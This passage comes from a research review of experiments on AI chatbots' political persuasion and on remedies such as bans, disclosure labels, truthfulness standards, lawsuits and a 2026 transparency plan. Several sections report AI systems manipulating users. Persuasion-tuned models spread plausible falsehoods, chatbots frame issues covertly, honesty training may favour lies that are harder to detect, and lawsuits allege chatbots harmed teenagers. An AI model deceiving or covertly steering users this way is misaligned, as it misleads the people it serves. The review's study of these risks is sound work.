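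In the other experiments, an "attitude" is a rating of agreement, which in Burtell and Woodside's terms is closer to an opinion. A shift in these ratings is a poor guide to what people do.

In the 2026 contest with humans, AI also raised more money for charity. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by 21p. These sums are small, and people may be harder to persuade when more is at stake.

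### How long does the effect last?

A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments retained 36% to 42% of the original effect. In Chen and colleagues' first study of Claude, 57% of the effect remained after five weeks.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the contest with humans again after 5 to 10 months. The effect of a single conversation with the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared.

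### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Almost all of these chatbots had instructions to persuade. But Burtell's more recent argument about left-leaning chatbots holds only if ordinary use shifts opinion too, or if companies steer their models on purpose.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model, which in some cases had instructions to argue for one side. On average, people moved 3.5 points towards the model's position, but the instructed models accounted for this shift. When the models had no such instructions, the researchers found no effect, and they could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

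This is the best evidence against the idea that a chatbot's default political lean is enough to change its users' views. It isn't conclusive, because a shift too small to detect in one conversation could add up over hundreds. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work by Potter and colleagues and by Yousefi and Madsen as evidence that ordinary conversations with chatbots can shift political views.

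In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people often treated an assistant as a neutral helper while it subtly framed defence spending in terms of particular values, and some changed their views. The framing was deliberate, as in the University of Washington experiment with biased chatbots. A company could do the same, although users who suspect a bias are harder to persuade, according to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026).

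### Relationships and bodies

The experiments described here mostly involve one or a few short conversations, so they provide little evidence about companion chatbots. Burtell and Woodside feared the trust that grows over months. They pointed to users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who soon felt comfortable sharing intimate details, which is evidence of trust but not persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, since these might sustain or increase the persuasive effect.

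Burtell and Woodside also thought that having no body would handicap AI. The contest with humans didn't test this, because the human persuaders were also limited to text. Text chatbots were more persuasive than videos of human advocates, but viewers couldn't converse with the videos. Earlier research found that political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, which suggests the handicap may be small. A fair test would compare a chatbot with a human persuader who is in the same room as the listener.

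### From one conversation to a population

A large effect on each person means little if few people have the conversation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues showed Facebook's parent company's users an advertisement offering $1 to talk with a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages. Combining that rate with other results gives a rough estimate of the average shift a month later:

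- **Immediate shift:** 9.4 points, the average in the 2025 experiments. This assumes that people who answer an advertisement are as persuadable as paid participants in the UK.
- **Share who talk:** 0.88%, or 73 out of 8,253. This assumes that everyone in the population sees the advertisement and responds at the same rate.
- **Share that remains after a month:** 40%, close to the figures for GPT-4o. This assumes that other models' effects fade equally fast.

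average shift = 9.4 × 0.0088 × 0.40 ≈ 0.03 points

The calculation also assumes that nobody argues back and that people don't pass their new views on. If a hypothetical 30% of the population talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, the average shift would be about 1.1 points, which could matter in a close election.

Reach therefore matters far more than small differences in persuasive skill. Advertisements are a weak way to reach people, but hundreds of millions already use chatbots every week, and political campaigns now reportedly use AI to text with voters.

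Cost is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that chatbots would work as well in real life as in a survey, while advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the median estimate of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, less than chatbots.

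### How the 2023 predictions have fared

| Prediction or concern | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of many replies makes AI more persuasive | Supported | Added 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for commercial ones |
| AI could out-persuade nearly all humans | Partly supported | True of the people tested in text conversations, but not yet shown in person |
| Personalisation greatly strengthens persuasion | Contradicted | Personal data added 0.43 points |
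| Persuasive AI may spread plausible falsehoods | Supported | Accuracy fell as persuasion rose, and users rarely noticed |
| AI can persuade without anyone intending it | Partly supported | Other studies report shifts, but the direct test above found none |
| Long relationships make AI more persuasive | Untested | These experiments used short conversations between strangers |
| Lack of a body is a handicap | Untested | No comparison here was face to face |

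## What remedies has Burtell proposed, and how have they fared?

In 2023, Burtell and Woodside considered four responses to persuasive AI: banning it, making it identify itself, making it truthful, and using the law against those who deploy it. They concluded that none would be fully effective. Since then, the EU has adopted a narrow ban and a duty to disclose the use of AI, and American families have sued chatbot companies over their children's deaths. In 2026, Burtell and Mahmood proposed a different remedy, requiring developers to publish how they design and test their models.

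### Banning persuasive AI

A complete ban on AI persuasion would remove the problem if it worked, but it would also outlaw much of AI, because almost anything might persuade someone. Burtell and Woodside give the example of Thailand's government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope that diners will think better of the country. Recommender systems, too, already influence people without making an argument. A narrower ban would leave loopholes.

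They also considered letting only a few trusted governments or companies use powerful systems. But few countries can filter foreign internet traffic, so a national rule might not stop a disinformation campaign from abroad. An international rule would require countries to accept each other as trusted users, which is unlikely. The plan would also concentrate persuasive power in a few hands, one of the dangers it is supposed to prevent.

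The EU's AI Act is narrower. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It would probably not cover a chatbot that changes someone's view of a tax by listing plausible facts, because the technique isn't clearly manipulative and the harm would be hard to prove.

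### Telling people that they are talking to AI

A developer can put a hidden signature in its model's output so that other software can flag the text as AI-generated. Governments can also require chatbots to tell users what they are. The EU had only proposed such a rule in 2023, but the duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

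The EU expects them to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation" (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Developers must also mark AI output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). It is too early to tell whether companies are complying.

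Burtell and Woodside objected that AI may persuade people even when they know it isn't human. Later evidence supports them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison of Leiden University tested 2,144 Americans who each held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told participants they would discuss the view with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their minds.

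Among people who received no warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. About a third of them abandoned it entirely, even though they knew they were talking to a machine. DiGiuseppe and Robison also cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought the AI was human. So the persuasive effect doesn't seem to depend on whether people think they are talking to a machine or a human.

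Labels may be more useful against fake crowds on social media, but whoever runs the fake accounts has every reason to remove them.

### Making AI truthful or honest

A system is truthful when its statements match the facts, and honest when they match what it believes. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is honest but not truthful. Burtell and Woodside take this distinction from *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Owain Evans and colleagues, which also separates two standards of truthfulness.

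Narrow truthfulness means avoiding false statements that the system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. Broad truthfulness also requires a system to avoid misleading people with true statements, to be informative, and to express the right amount of confidence. A chatbot that lists a policy's real costs and omits its benefits could meet the narrow standard but not the broad one. The broad standard is more desirable but harder to achieve.

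The two ways to enforce either standard are certification and adjudication. In certification, people or other AI systems examine how a developer built a model and judge whether it is likely to be truthful. In adjudication, they check statements after the model has made them. Adjudication could also protect users directly if a second AI system read a chatbot's messages and warned the user about false or deceptive ones. Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown that automated checking is possible on a large scale, although they checked their chatbots' claims for research, not to warn users.

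Training can improve truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, post-training with human feedback raised GPT-4's score from about 29% to 59%, according to Burtell and Woodside.

But Burtell and Woodside say that training a model to be honest could backfire. If training penalises a model whenever it says something it doesn't believe, the model could avoid the penalty by no longer making a false statement or by coming to believe it. In the second case it would be honest but wrong, which they call self-deception. And if the penalty applies only when someone catches the lie, training may favour lies that are harder to detect. Burtell and Woodside cite no experiment in which either happened. They also note that some falsehoods are harmless or useful, such as fiction and white lies.

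A truthful system can still be very persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT not to invent evidence, and it still changed many people's minds. Truthfulness rules would help with false claims, which become more common when developers push a model to persuade. They would do less about a company choosing which true facts its users hear, a practice that only the broad standard covers.

### Lawsuits and advertising law

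If people could successfully sue over harm from persuasive AI, companies would be more reluctant to release systems that deceive. In 2023, Burtell and Woodside knew of no major liability case that had succeeded.

They also considered advertising law. The US Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive advertisements but doesn't evaluate "puffery", exaggerated praise such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers recognise it as sales talk. Customers may take the same words much more seriously from an AI assistant they trust, so regulators might need a different rule for chatbots.

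Liability is a more serious threat to companies now than it was in 2023. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used a Character.AI companion chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge ruled on whether the chatbot was a product. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) reports that the judge found it was, but a summary from George Mason University (2026) says only that it "may be considered" one. The classification matters because under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a defect caused the harm but not that the company was careless.

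The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reported that they also agreed "in principle" to settle suits by other families. A settlement can compensate a family, but it doesn't establish that the companies were liable or set a precedent for other courts.

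*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

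The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order on handling the suits together, includes Raine's case. By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, to which strict product liability would not apply.

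One of the newer suits is close to Burtell and Woodside's idea of AI persuasion. According to his lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT drew his 15-year-old son into philosophical conversations and convinced him that life was suffering. No court has yet tested this account at trial.

Other cases are moving forward. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

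These suits may make companies more careful with vulnerable users, but they are a poor remedy for political persuasion. Unlike a bereaved parent, who can point to a death, a voter whose opinion moved a few points after a slanted conversation may never notice and would struggle to prove a loss.

### Models that escape the rules

All of these remedies face what Burtell and Woodside call the problem of proliferation. Training a leading model cost millions of dollars even in 2023, which hobbyists couldn't afford but governments, many companies and possibly some terrorist groups could. Running a finished model is far cheaper. Burtell and Woodside estimate that anyone could run an open model the size of GPT-3 on rented chips for less than $20 an hour. A ban on open models wouldn't fully solve this, because a stolen model, unlike stolen uranium, can be copied across the internet.

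Persuasive models have since become much smaller. The Llama model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to match an older GPT-4o is less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size. Companies can also imitate a model without stealing it. They train their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with ChatGPT, as the America First Policy Institute brief notes.

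Rules for large companies can still be useful despite proliferation, because influence on public opinion depends on reach, and a handful of companies run the most widely used chatbots.

### The 2026 disclosure plan

The largest companies are the main target of the America First Policy Institute brief. Burtell and Mahmood recommend that Congress pass laws to require or protect five things:

1. **System specifications.** The largest developers would publish how they mean their models to behave, including intended values, policies for different kinds of content, known limitations and changes made in post-training.
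2. **Safety plans.** Developers of the most advanced models would describe the risks they have identified, including risks to children, and what they have done about them.
3. **Evaluation results.** These developers would publish how they test their models and what they find, including on political neutrality, child safety and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.
4. **Incident reports.** They would disclose serious failures, such as security breaches or harm to a child, without having to reveal trade secrets.
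5. **Whistleblower protection.** Employees who report unsafe practices or broken transparency commitments would be safe from retaliation, and could receive a share of any resulting penalty.

For the first three, the federal government could also use its buying power to encourage disclosure.

The approach is quite different from the one in 2023:

| | 2023 paper | 2026 brief |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Persuasive AI of any origin | Hidden choices by large developers |
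| Remedies | Bans, AI labels, truthfulness, legal remedies | Published specifications, plans, tests and incidents; whistleblower protection |
| What would change | What AI systems may do or say | What companies must reveal |
| Who applies the pressure | Mainly regulators and courts | Mainly customers and courts |
| Open or copied models | A general obstacle to regulation | No specific remedy |

Burtell and Mahmood expect disclosure to work in two ways. If a company's documents reveal that it steers its chatbot towards a political goal, customers can switch to another chatbot. And if companies publish their safeguards, a court can compare a defendant's safeguards with those of the rest of the industry and decide whether the defendant fell below a reasonable standard of care.

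They use Raine's case to show why mandatory disclosure matters. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but took no further action. The public learned of this only because his family sued. With mandatory disclosure, parents might have known about such failures earlier.

Burtell and Mahmood propose that the government require companies to disclose which values their models have, but not dictate where companies "set the ideological dial". This avoids giving the party in power control over what chatbots say about politics.

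The principle is hard to apply because requiring tests of "ideological neutrality" already means choosing what counts as neutral. Government purchasing creates a similar difficulty. In a December 2025 article cited by DiGiuseppe and Robison, Reuters reported that the United States would require companies selling AI to the federal government to measure political bias. Publishing a measurement leaves the choice of values to the company, but the government would put pressure on that choice if it refused to buy models that scored badly.

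California already required part of the plan when the brief appeared. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, makes large developers publish their approach to catastrophic risks, report on new models at release, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects certain whistleblowers. But the law focuses on catastrophic risks and doesn't include Burtell and Mahmood's proposal that companies publish their models' political values.

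### Would people use the information?

Most users probably won't read a long technical document. Burtell and Mahmood partly anticipate this and expect child-safety groups to turn test results into simple guidance, as they do with film ratings. Journalists could do the same for political values. The brief gives the example of Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which a whistleblower leaked to Reuters in 2025. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after journalists asked about them, without customers having to leave en masse.

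The Leiden experiment gives some idea of how users respond when information about bias reaches them. Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison showed one group a general warning that AI can be biased despite efforts to correct it. The warning had no detectable effect on persuasion. A second group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed, and this message made the chatbot 23% less persuasive. A third group received the same message along with facts about Sam Altman's political ties and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, which reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%).

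Specific information therefore seems to work better than a vague disclaimer, which is encouraging for Burtell and Mahmood's plan. Participants who read the strongest message wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, which somewhat supports the idea that customers would react to evidence of bias.

But the researchers showed the message directly to paid participants, and 20% to 24% still couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about bias. A document on a company's website would reach far fewer people. Even with the strongest warning, the chatbot retained about 72% of its persuasive effect.

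More troublingly, the warnings worked on supporters of both parties. Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left, Democrats read that it leaned right, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found no clear difference in how strongly the two groups reacted. People were responding to an accusation of bias against their own side. A politician could make the same accusation against an accurate chatbot, and in this experiment the warnings made people less receptive to corrections that most economists would endorse.

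Customer choice might not produce more neutral chatbots either. Some people will want one that matches their politics, and clear labels would help them find it.

### Can outsiders check what companies publish?

A specification describes what a developer intends, but the model may behave differently. Burtell and Mahmood acknowledge that even companies that publish specifications, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, don't give enough detail for outsiders to tell whether a model follows them. They ask for more detail and for test results but wouldn't require an independent audit. Their proposal would therefore depend heavily on companies testing themselves honestly and on employees reporting those that don't.

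Outsiders can test chatbots themselves, although political tests are difficult to interpret. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiments showed that a chatbot's answers can change with the information it has about the person asking, so an auditor may not see the same behaviour as an ordinary user does. A company can also change a system prompt overnight, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

The safety plans have a further weakness. Developers would have to list the risks they have identified and the safeguards they have adopted, "if any", so a company could comply by admitting that it had no safeguards. Customers or the courts would have to pressure it to add some. Publication might even discourage testing, because a company that looks for fewer problems has fewer to disclose and gives plaintiffs less to use against it. Requiring a minimum set of tests would reduce that incentive, but the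 government would then have to decide which tests matter.
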